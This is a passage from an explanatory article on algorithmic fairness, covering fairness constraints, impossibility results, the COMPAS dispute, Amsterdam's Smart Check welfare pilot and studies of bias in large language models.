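Suppose the groups are equal in size and a wrong approval and a wrong refusal each carry a penalty of 1, so the model approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. The method then adds 0.2 to the penalty for approving anyone in A and subtracts 0.2 for anyone in B. If an applicant from B will repay with probability *p*, the average penalty is (1 − *p*) − 0.2 for approval and *p* for refusal, so the model approves when *p* is above 40%. For A, the cut-off rises to 60%.

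The result is usually a random mixture of models from different rounds. If one model puts B's approval rate 10 points below A's and another puts it 5 points above, the lender can close the gap by using the first for a random third of its decisions and the second for the rest. Two identical applicants may then get different decisions. When there are only a few groups, a developer can avoid this by trying a range of penalties for the gap and choosing a single model, though it may be slightly less accurate or less fair than the mixture.

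Agarwal and colleagues tested several methods on data about income, reoffending, bar exams and, from a Dutch census, occupations. Almost all of the methods could greatly reduce the gaps with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger for the occupation data. The reductions method generally did at least as well as the others. It requires data on people's groups during training but not when the finished model makes decisions. Without that data, the model can favour a group only through other inputs that are correlated with membership.

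### Separate cut-offs

Hardt and colleagues leave the model unchanged and instead choose decision cut-offs for each group that satisfy the fairness measure with the lowest expected loss. For equal opportunity, one cut-off per group is enough. Equalized odds usually requires two cut-offs for some groups, with a lottery for people who score between them, because a single cut-off per group can rarely match both error rates across groups.

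They tried this on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, divided by race into four groups. They imagined a lender that makes money on applicants with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default, then calculated how much profit it would keep under each rule.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each group | 100% |
| Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
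| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

When the lender used the same cut-off for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would not. Equal opportunity closed that gap and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because it required the lender to judge every group as inaccurately as the group whose scores were least informative.

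Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is as accurate as possible, no other method can do better on these measures than adjusting cut-offs afterwards. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) reports a similar result in practice, from more than 11,000 models trained for 11 tasks. In every case, adjusting the most accurate model matched the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates. An organisation may therefore not need to change how it trains its models, provided it knows each person's group and may lawfully use that information in the decision.

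### Returning no model

A model that meets a constraint on its training data may still violate it with new people. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, designed algorithms that return a model only if it passes a statistical test. They call these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines a measure *g* that is above zero when the model's behaviour is unacceptable, and chooses the largest acceptable probability of failure, δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

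P(*g* ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm divides the data into two parts. It uses the first to find an accurate model that seems likely to pass the test, and the second to calculate a cautious upper limit for *g*. If that limit is above zero, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

Suppose a university will accept a difference of at most 0.05 grade points between a model's average errors for men and for women. In a test on 4,000 students, the difference is 0.02, with a margin of error of 0.04. The true difference could be as large as 0.06, so the algorithm returns no model. With 16,000 students the margin would fall to 0.02, and the same model would pass.

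Thomas and colleagues tested fairness constraints on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The difference was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to *AI Safety*, UMass Amherst's web page about the research. Their new algorithms kept it within 0.05, with about 95% confidence. The researchers also predicted whether students would average above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Their algorithm reliably met all five, while two competing methods, including the software by Agarwal and colleagues, each violated at least one.

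Another experiment compared a firm limit with a penalty in simulated insulin treatment. A standard algorithm often proposed treatment that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials.

When the framework returns no model, the data may be too few or the user may have asked for incompatible things. The organisation must still make its decisions, perhaps by a less fair method. Thomas and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework can't prevent harms the user never considered. If teachers had marked women unfairly, the test would not reveal it, because it compares predictions with the recorded grades.

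### When a constraint improves accuracy

Kearns told Akst that if the most accurate model discriminates, removing the discrimination will by definition make it less accurate. This is true if accuracy is measured against correct labels. But when the labels are biased, a fairness constraint can lower a model's measured accuracy while making more of its predictions correct. Blum and Stangl (2020), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that requiring equal opportunity can sometimes recover the best possible rule from badly biased records.

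Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, 50 of whom are qualified and hold a certificate that shows it. The records are correct for A, but they list 30 of B's 50 qualified people as unqualified. Ordinary training minimises recorded errors, and most of B's certificate holders are recorded as unqualified, so the trained model rejects all 50.

| Rule | Recorded errors | True errors | Recorded true positive rate, A and B |
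|---|---|---|---|
| Accept certificate holders in A only | 20/200 = 10% | 50/200 = 25% | 100% and 0% |
| Accept certificate holders in both groups | 30/200 = 15% | 0% | 100% and 100% |
| Reject everyone | 70/200 = 35% | 100/200 = 50% | 0% and 0% |
| Accept everyone | 130/200 = 65% | 100/200 = 50% | 100% and 100% |

The first rule has the fewest recorded errors, but it violates equal opportunity. The model could reject every certificate holder in B only if it also rejected every one in A, where the records are accurate, and this would raise its recorded error to 35%. The best remaining choice is to accept certificate holders in both groups, which is the correct rule, and the model finds it without anyone correcting any labels.

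This works because equal opportunity considers only people whom the records list as qualified. The errors struck B's qualified people at random, so the 20 who remain are representative of all 50. Some other fairness measures would rule out the correct answer:

| Measure, calculated from the biased records | Group A | Group B | Does the correct rule pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% | Yes |
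| True positive rate | 50/50 = 100% | 20/20 = 100% | Yes |
| False positive rate | 0/50 = 0% | 30/80 = 38% | No |
| Precision | 50/50 = 100% | 20/50 = 40% | No |

Demographic parity, the first measure, passes here only because no records are missing. In an example from Blum and Stangl, half of the qualified members of the disadvantaged group, B, are absent from the data. The correct rule then accepts a third of the people recorded in B and half of those in A, which violates demographic parity.

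Reweighting would also work in the certificate example, but it can fail when some records are missing and others are wrong. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, and B has 50 qualified and 150 unqualified people. Two thirds of B's unqualified people are missing from the data, and half of its qualified people are wrongly labeled unqualified. The records then show 25 qualified people out of 100, the same share as in A, so reweighting changes nothing and the wrong labels remain.

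### The conditions of the theorem

Blum and Stangl's theorem covers both kinds of bias together. Let *r* be B's share of the population and η the chance that even the best rule is wrong about a person. Let β₊ and β₋ be the chances that a qualified and an unqualified member of B appear in the data, and let ν be the chance that a qualified member who does appear has the wrong label. With equal opportunity as a constraint, training recovers the best rule if

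(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition ensures that the best rule has fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone, and the second ensures that it has fewer than accepting everyone. In the certificate example, *r* is 0.5, η is 0, both βs are 1 and ν is 0.6, so the left-hand sides are 0.4 and 1, and both conditions hold.

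The method relies on group A's accurate records, so group A has to be large enough. In the example, if B made up more than five sixths of the population, the first condition would fail and the constrained model would reject everyone. Both conditions hold however severe the bias is if B makes up no more than a quarter of the population, the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, and some of B's qualified people remain in the data with the correct label.

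Blum and Stangl also make several assumptions that do not appear in the formulas. The best rule must accept the same share of each group and be equally accurate for both. The model must be able to tell the groups apart and have unlimited data. The bias must affect B's qualified people at random. If assessors were more likely to reject qualified people from B who had gone to particular schools, the remaining successes would no longer be representative.

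A later paper, *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023), extends the theorem to cases where some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others'. It also extends the theorem to other kinds of data and models, provided the most accurate rule is fair and meets a technical robustness condition. Someone must still know before training begins that the most accurate rule is fair.

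### Two causes, one set of records

In the certificate example, the records may instead be correct, and the certificate may be a weaker sign of ability in B, where the schools that award it have less money. In that case, only 20 of B's 50 certificate holders would be qualified. The data would be the same, but the constraint would have the opposite effect on accuracy.

| Model | True errors if B's labels are wrong | True errors if B's labels are right |
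|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25% | 10% |
| Training with equal opportunity | 0% | 15% |

If the labels are right, 30 of the 50 people the constrained model accepts from B are unqualified. More data of the same kind, however much, would not show which column applies, because both explanations predict the same records.

Hardt and colleagues prove a more general version of this point with two imaginary scores. The first depends partly on something like the languages a person speaks at home, which indicates the person's group but doesn't otherwise help predict whether they will repay. The second depends on wealth, which differs between groups and directly affects repayment. The first looks like profiling and the second like ordinary lending, but the researchers construct a case in which the scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same statistics. Any test based on those statistics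 must therefore give the same result for both scores. Even data on the underlying features would not be enough to distinguish them unless someone knew what the features meant and how they affected repayment.

Supporters of a constraint therefore need a reason to believe that the gap comes from the records rather than from the groups' qualifications. Blum and Stangl point to alleged crimes for which groups have very different arrest rates but similar rates of offending. This is plausible for drug use, where health surveys provide separate evidence, but harder to establish for loan defaults. Some people may accept that the records are right and still support a constraint because they believe an organisation should bear part of the burden of past injustice. That is a moral position, which the theorem neither supports nor undermines.

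### Better measurement instead

The main alternative to a constraint is to fix whatever caused the gap. The hospital algorithm described earlier selected many more Black patients when it was trained to predict illness instead of spending, without any fairness constraint. A constraint on the original model could also have raised the number of Black patients selected, but the model would still have chosen those with the highest predicted spending within each group, who were not necessarily the sickest.

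Better inputs can help when the label is sound. The employer with one coached group and one uncoached group needed to know who had been coached, and a lender whose applicants have thin credit files needs more information about them. Sometimes a different decision is the better remedy. A lender that can't tell which members of a group will repay could offer them small first loans and learn from the results, instead of refusing them all.

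*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) offers a remedy for organisations that can't replace a biased label. The organisation writes down how it thinks the bias arose, for example that lenders refused 10% of the people in poor neighbourhoods who could have repaid. The model predicts the unbiased label, and during training a small program converts this into a prediction of the biased label, which is compared with the records. After training, the organisation can discard the program and use the model's predictions of the unbiased label. It doesn't have to choose between competing definitions of fairness, and the researchers report better results than with methods that assume a fixed type of bias or definition of fairness.

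However, someone has to know how strong the bias was. In the certificate example, 40% of B's certificate holders have a favourable label. That fits a true rate of 100% with 60% of the qualified mislabelled, a true rate of 50% with 20% mislabelled, or a true rate of 40% with no errors. Adriaensen and colleagues explain that a model can't learn the bias and the correct predictions together, because several answers fit the records equally well. They rely on expert knowledge or a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels.

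Supporters of better measurement make assumptions too: that a better label exists, that the organisation can afford to collect it, and that any remaining gap is acceptable. None of these is certain, and an organisation may have little reason to improve its data if its mistakes harm a disadvantaged group rather than the organisation itself.

A constraint can change that incentive. Under equal opportunity, a lender that predicts badly for one group has to approve more of its risky members to approve enough of those who would repay. The lender then bears the cost of its poor predictions, which it can reduce by collecting better information. But Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting the cut-offs only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option. Their advice is sensible when the cause of the gap is known and fixable. Otherwise, a constraint may be the best available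 protection, though an organisation that adopts one on grounds of accuracy is guessing about the cause.

A small trial can often replace the guess. In the certificate example, the organisation could accept ten certificate holders from B and have assessors judge their work without knowing who did it. All ten should do well if the old labels were wrong, but only about four if the labels were right.

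## What goes wrong when fairness constraints are imposed?

Constraining one measure of fairness usually makes another less equal, and simple counting shows why. Suppose a share *p* of a group would repay a loan, and the model approves a share TPR of those good payers (the true positive rate). Approved good payers then make up *p* × TPR of the group. If the model's precision is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved defaulters for each of them. At a precision of 83%, for example, there is one defaulter for every five good payers. Dividing the approved defaulters by all the defaulters in the group, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

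FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova based her proof about COMPAS on this identity. In the loan table from the first section, precision was 83% in both groups, but the true positive rate was 83% in group A and 75% in group B. Suppose the lender lowers A's true positive rate to 75% without changing precision. It then approves 45 good payers and 9 defaulters from A, and 30 good payers and 6 defaulters from B. Since A has 40 defaulters and B has 60, the false positive rate is 22.5% in A and 10% in B.

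To equalise those rates as well, the lender would have to approve only 4 of A's defaulters. Its precision in A would then be 45/49, or 92%, compared with 83% in B. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model never approves a defaulter.

This matters less when the base rates are close. If 42% of A and 40% of B would repay, the same precision and true positive rate give false positive rates of 10.9% and 10%. Few people would call that gap unfair. The theorem rules out exact equality, but an organisation whose groups have similar base rates can come close to it on every measure.

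The same conflict arises in scores. A score is calibrated if 70%, for example, means a 70% chance of the predicted outcome in every group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, shows that when base rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can be calibrated and also give good payers the same average score in every group and defaulters the same average score in every group.

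Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. If two groups' data differ at all, some further criterion will detect the difference, even when base rates are equal. But this is a demanding idea of fairness, because the difference may harm nobody. The paper also shows that adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the largest difference a checklist can miss, and that approximate fairness remains possible.

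### The COMPAS figures

The COMPAS dispute shows how large the conflict can be when base rates differ widely. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. The table counts medium and high scores as "higher-risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
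| Rated higher-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low-risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher-risk | 63% | 59% |

By the identity, if the tool had had the same precision and true positive rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27%, still 17 points below the Black rate, because the white base rate was lower. Northpointe therefore could not have closed the gap without giving up roughly equal precision or making the tool much more accurate.

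Despite this explanation, the gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova calculates that if a higher-risk rating added two years to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months longer on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. If the rating led to extra support instead of punishment, the same gap would favour Black defendants.

The base rates are open to question. ProPublica counted only offences that led to a jail booking, so heavier policing of one group would raise its recorded rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake lowers precision but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

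Northpointe's defence also depended on which groups it compared. Among defendants with high scores, 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended. A judge who interpreted scores the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the danger from women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Which measure tracks unfairness?

If the measures conflict, perhaps some of them have little to do with fairness. Brian Hedden defends this view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* with an example about coins. Everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and goes into one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the labels and predicts heads for anyone whose coin has a greater than 50% chance. No algorithm could predict better, and this one ignores the rooms, so it seems clearly fair.

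Suppose 100 people in each of two rooms flip a coin once. In room A, 60 people have a 75% chance of heads and 40 have a 12.5% chance. In room B, 50 people have a 60% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. On average, 50 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 45/50 = 90% | 30/50 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 15/50 = 30% | 20/50 = 40% |
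| Precision | 45/60 = 75% | 30/50 = 60% |

The algorithm fails all four measures from the first section. It passes calibration because a coin with a 60% chance of heads lands heads 60% of the time in either room. Hedden therefore makes an exception for calibration. He accepts that violating the other criteria can still be evidence that something is wrong.

Hedden's coin example is unusually simple because the coins' labels are correct and complete, whereas a credit file may contain less information about one group than another, or record past mistreatment. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one reply to Hedden accepts his example but argues that it does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. The reply argues that the other criteria are still relevant to those systems and that some may even be necessary.

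Deborah Hellman takes almost the opposite view of the COMPAS dispute in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She argues that Northpointe's measure concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how the judge should act. A score can mean the same thing for everyone and still be a poor basis for jailing people. She gives more weight to the balance between false positives and false negatives. In the COMPAS table, false positives were the more common error for Black defendants and false negatives for white defendants. Such an imbalance may indicate that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice.

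Hellman's preferred remedy is greater accuracy, which can reduce both kinds of error. For example, unstable housing may predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people, so a tool with data on defendants' race could use housing only where it was informative. Using race this way raises legal questions, although Hellman thinks the law is less of an obstacle than many assume.

The public does not agree on a standard either. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,193 people. Participants of all political views approved of algorithms that ignored group membership and condemned those that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about algorithms that favoured marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as the neutral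 ones, while conservatives rated them as badly as the discriminatory ones. In bail decisions, racial minorities and the majority disagreed. Telling participants about past injustice made no difference. The researchers attribute the disagreement partly to different beliefs about who is marginalised.

### When a constraint hurts the group it should help

Separate standards for two groups can harm people in both. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies and co-authors showed that a court trying to prevent as much crime as possible through its bail decisions would detain everyone above a single level of risk, whereas several common fairness constraints require a different level for each race. In the Broward County data, the resulting loss of public safety could be large.

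Suppose a court can detain 60 people, and the 60 most dangerous defendants are 40 from group A and 20 from group B. If it must detain 30 from each group, it might release ten people from A with a 55% chance of offending and detain ten from B with a 45% chance. It should then expect one more offence. The ten people from B would also be in jail while more dangerous people from A were free. If offenders mostly harm their neighbours, A's neighbourhoods would suffer much of the extra crime. This assumes that the risk estimates are correct. If heavy policing has inflated the estimates for A, the ten people from A may be no more dangerous than the ten from B.

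In lending, the harm can come later. Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and co-authors (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, considered what happens to borrowers' credit scores after a decision. Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. A borrower who will repay with probability *p* can expect a change of

75*p* − 150(1 − *p*)

which is positive only when *p* is above 67%. In the original loan table, the model approved 30 good payers and 6 defaulters from group B, so the group gained 1,350 points in total. Demographic parity would require 60 approvals, at least 20 of them for defaulters, and the group's total gain would then be zero at best.

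But this calculation also gives a reason to constrain the lender. At the costs assumed earlier, the lender approves only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Applicants with a chance between 67% and 80% would benefit from a loan on average but can't get one. A constraint that lowers the cut-off into this range helps group B, but lowering it much further does harm. Liu, Dean and their co-authors proved that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can improve a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. The lender therefore needs to know how loans affect borrowers as well as how likely they are to repay.

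Reweighting can hurt a group more directly. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated a medical model for a population in which 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority had an illness. The minority made up a fifth of the population, so the overall rate was 10.7%. Reweighting therefore gives each ill person in the minority a weight of 10.7/13.5, or 0.79, and each ill person in the majority a weight of 1.07. As a result, the model learns to find the illness less often in the minority, even though the minority has the higher rate of illness.

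Across 3,000 simulated datasets, the minority's false negative rate rose by six percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. The gap between the groups narrowed, but roughly three quarters of that improvement came from these extra misses. The pattern appeared in six kinds of model. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an organisation that checked only accuracy and the gap would have counted this as a success.

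The simulations used correct diagnoses. But if doctors screen a minority too rarely, its recorded rate of the condition may be lower than the majority's even though its true rate is higher. Reweighting would then raise the minority's predicted risk and partly correct for the missed diagnoses. As in the certificate example, reweighting can help or harm, depending on whether the recorded difference is real.

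### Discrimination that survives the constraint

A constraint can also appear to succeed because the organisation tests it only on people it has already selected. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups, A and B, would repay a loan. A prejudiced lender approved 80 of them in A but only the 40 with the strongest files in B. It has repayment records only for the people it approved. The lender then adopts a new model and sets a cut-off for each group so that the model approves 75% of the good payers in those records, which is 60 people in A and 30 in B. If the people it originally refused all have weaker files and fall below the new cut-offs, the model approves 60% of all good payers in A and 30% in B, but an audit of the records would show 75% for both groups.

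A model adjusted for fairness may still be unfair if its records cover only the people whom earlier decision-makers selected, a problem that Kallus and Zhou (2018) call residual unfairness. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, they prove that, under certain conditions, such a model continues to disadvantage the same group that the decision-makers did. They found that the usual adjustments had this effect in New York's stop-and-frisk records. Giving more weight to recorded people who resemble the missing ones can correct the calculation, but this requires separate data on the whole population. Liu and colleagues show that an auditor can estimate the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness if the recorded features explain all of the relevant selection, which they do not when selectors act on information missing from the file.

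Changing the training data until the groups look alike has a similar weakness. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, cites a study in which Sariola and co-authors resampled hiring records to give the groups equal base rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but the researchers still found a gap of about 10 percentage points when they used data from an audit study.

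Narla tested separate cut-offs on models in areas including criminal justice, lending, health and education. When the original gap in favourable or unfavourable decisions was above 20 percentage points, the cut-offs reduced it in 9 of 14 cases. When it was below 5 points, they widened it in 3 of 4. In all five large-gap cases where the cut-offs had failed, they reduced the gap after Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs on data not used to train the model. This suggests that many failures come from fitting cut-offs to chance patterns. Four cases are too few to establish a rule about small gaps, but they are a reason to measure the gap before trying to fix it.

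A constraint may also make a model treat people differently by race or sex even if neither is an input. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and co-authors, 2022) found that neural networks trained to satisfy demographic parity often did so by inferring each person's group. The more strongly the researchers enforced parity, the more accurately they could predict race or sex from the network's internal state. The networks' decisions closely resembled those of a system that openly predicts the group and then adjusts the score.

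This is a serious objection for organisations that chose such a method to avoid using the attribute. The method also creates a new kind of error, because a woman whom the network misclassifies as a man gets the adjustment for men. But a model can hardly close a gap between groups without some information that distinguishes them. Lohaus and co-authors suggest making the adjustment explicit so that people can at least see it and argue about it, though whether it is legal is a separate question.

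### How much accuracy does a constraint cost?

In practice, fairness constraints often reduce accuracy only slightly. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that had to choose whom to help with limited resources. They adjusted the selections so that the programmes would reach more similar shares of the people in need in each group. Fairness improved substantially in every setting, with almost no loss of accuracy.

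The reason may be that people near a cut-off tend to have similar scores. Suppose a programme has 100 places. The last ten people it would admit each have a 50% chance of needing help, and the next ten each have a 49% chance. Replacing the first group with the second reduces the expected number of correct choices by only 0.1. In the New York bail simulation, too, requiring equal release rates for all races made the results only slightly worse.

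The loss from imposing a fairness constraint is not always negligible. Hardt and colleagues' hypothetical lender lost 30% of its maximum profit under demographic parity, partly because the groups' credit scores differed so much. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani studied programmes that provided help, so their results may not carry over to a lender that loses money on every default. Average accuracy can also hide harm to a minority. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members of the minority amounted to only about 16 per 10,000 people in the whole population, which improvements elsewhere could easily offset in the average.

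### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair model, and tested it on real applicants. Caseworkers there check each new welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworkers' first check, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them.

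The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality, age or postcode. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis based on results the city supplied, describes two problems with these records. Staff had some discretion over which cases to label as worth investigating. More than half of the cases had that label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

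The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff checked the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The table gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
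|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants. The last row shows that flags were more often correct for them, as expected from the identity. These figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants in the data needed investigation.

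Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Doing so does not equalise false positive rates. If 15% of all applicants in each group were wrongly flagged, the model would still flag about 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 28% of the Dutch ones. Those non-Dutch applicants could reasonably object to counting this as equal treatment.

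To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigation and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The share of applicants wrongly flagged became almost equal across the two groups, but the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between them. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already been more likely to flag wrongly. The city had not checked for bias against them.

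The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register dates it from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

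Nobody has established why. The pilot probably flagged too many people because its cut-off was too low, since problem cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher cut-off could have fixed that. The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting had lowered scores for non-Western applicants and raised them for Western applicants, and this adjustment may have been too large for the people who applied in 2023. Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot had scored 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% difference would mean 98 wrongly flagged women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

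The project team wanted another year of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found such a biased model very difficult to justify. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

When the pilot ended, caseworkers took over again, but they were biased too. The city had tested them as well as the model, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. His point is fair, though a model applies any bias it has to every applicant, while caseworkers may differ from one another.

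### Can a formula capture fairness?

Some critics think Amsterdam's mistake was to look for a formula at all. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and co-authors argue that people settle what is fair in particular contexts, through procedures and often through dispute, so no mathematical definition can settle it. They also warn against studying a model apart from the people who use it, and against assuming that a problem needs a technical solution.

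Most of the objections in Amsterdam were of this kind. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A better balance of false flags would not have addressed that objection. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women worse off. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

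A formula can also give false assurance. The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still gives the result from before the pilot, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

A decision-maker who avoids stating a fairness criterion still applies one. Caseworkers decided which applications looked suspicious, and their choices, like the model's, affected how wrongful investigations were distributed among groups. Nobody had measured that distribution until the city needed a comparison for Smart Check. Writing the criterion down also allowed outsiders to object that the city had chosen the wrong one.

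Both arguments can be right. A council can first debate whether to profile applicants at all, then require anyone who profiles them, with or without a model, to report who is affected by the errors. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but had postponed it several times by the time of the 2025 investigation.

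## Do language models obey an instruction not to discriminate?

To make its welfare model fairer, Amsterdam had to choose a measure of fairness and reweight its training data. An employer that screens applicants with a large language model can instead write "do not discriminate" in the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. This takes almost no work and requires no data on anyone's race or sex. A fairness constraint in a conventional model changes what training minimises or how scores become decisions, whereas an instruction only adds text to the prompt, with no guarantee that the model will follow it.

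### Associations that nobody labelled

During self-supervised pretraining, a language model learns associations by learning to predict the next word. Suppose a pronoun follows the words "the nurse said that" 100 times in its training text, and it is "she" 90 times and "he" ten times. The most accurate prediction is then 90% for "she" and 10% for "he", and a model that gave each pronoun 50% would have a larger error. The model learns subtler patterns in the same way, such as the traits that writers tend to attribute to people who speak in a certain way. The training text has no column of past decisions that an auditor could examine for prejudice, as a hiring dataset does.

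Developers then train the model further, in a step called post-training. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Raters can mark down an answer that insults a group, but they cannot mark down an association that has not appeared in any answer. Post-training can therefore produce polite answers to questions that mention race while barely changing the model's other predictions about people.

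Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues found this pattern in 12 models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, 2024). They gave the models short texts, such as tweets, in either African American English or standard American English. One text began "I be so happy" and its counterpart began "I am so happy". The models predicted which adjectives described the writer. The texts never mentioned race, so any difference in the predictions had to come from the way the texts were written.

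When the researchers asked GPT-4 explicitly about African Americans, its top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For writers of African American English, the top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Among surveys of Americans' stereotypes from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012, the 1933 survey was closest to the models' associations with the dialect, which were even more negative. A general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar did not adequately explain these associations.

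The associations also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to suggest convicting them or sentencing them to death. Training on human feedback did not reduce this prejudice, and it widened the gap between the models' explicit statements and their associations with the dialect. The decisions were based on very little text, and companies have since replaced the models. However, the mechanism matters for hiring because removing an applicant's name leaves their dialect as a proxy for race.

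### Passing one test and failing another

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, began with a model that seemed to have little bias. On questions that didn't contain enough information for an answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time instead of relying on a stereotype. The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words with social groups. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two names or group labels after each. For a woman's name, a man's name, and words about home and work, the score is

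bias = share of the woman's words that are about home + share of the man's words that are about work − 1

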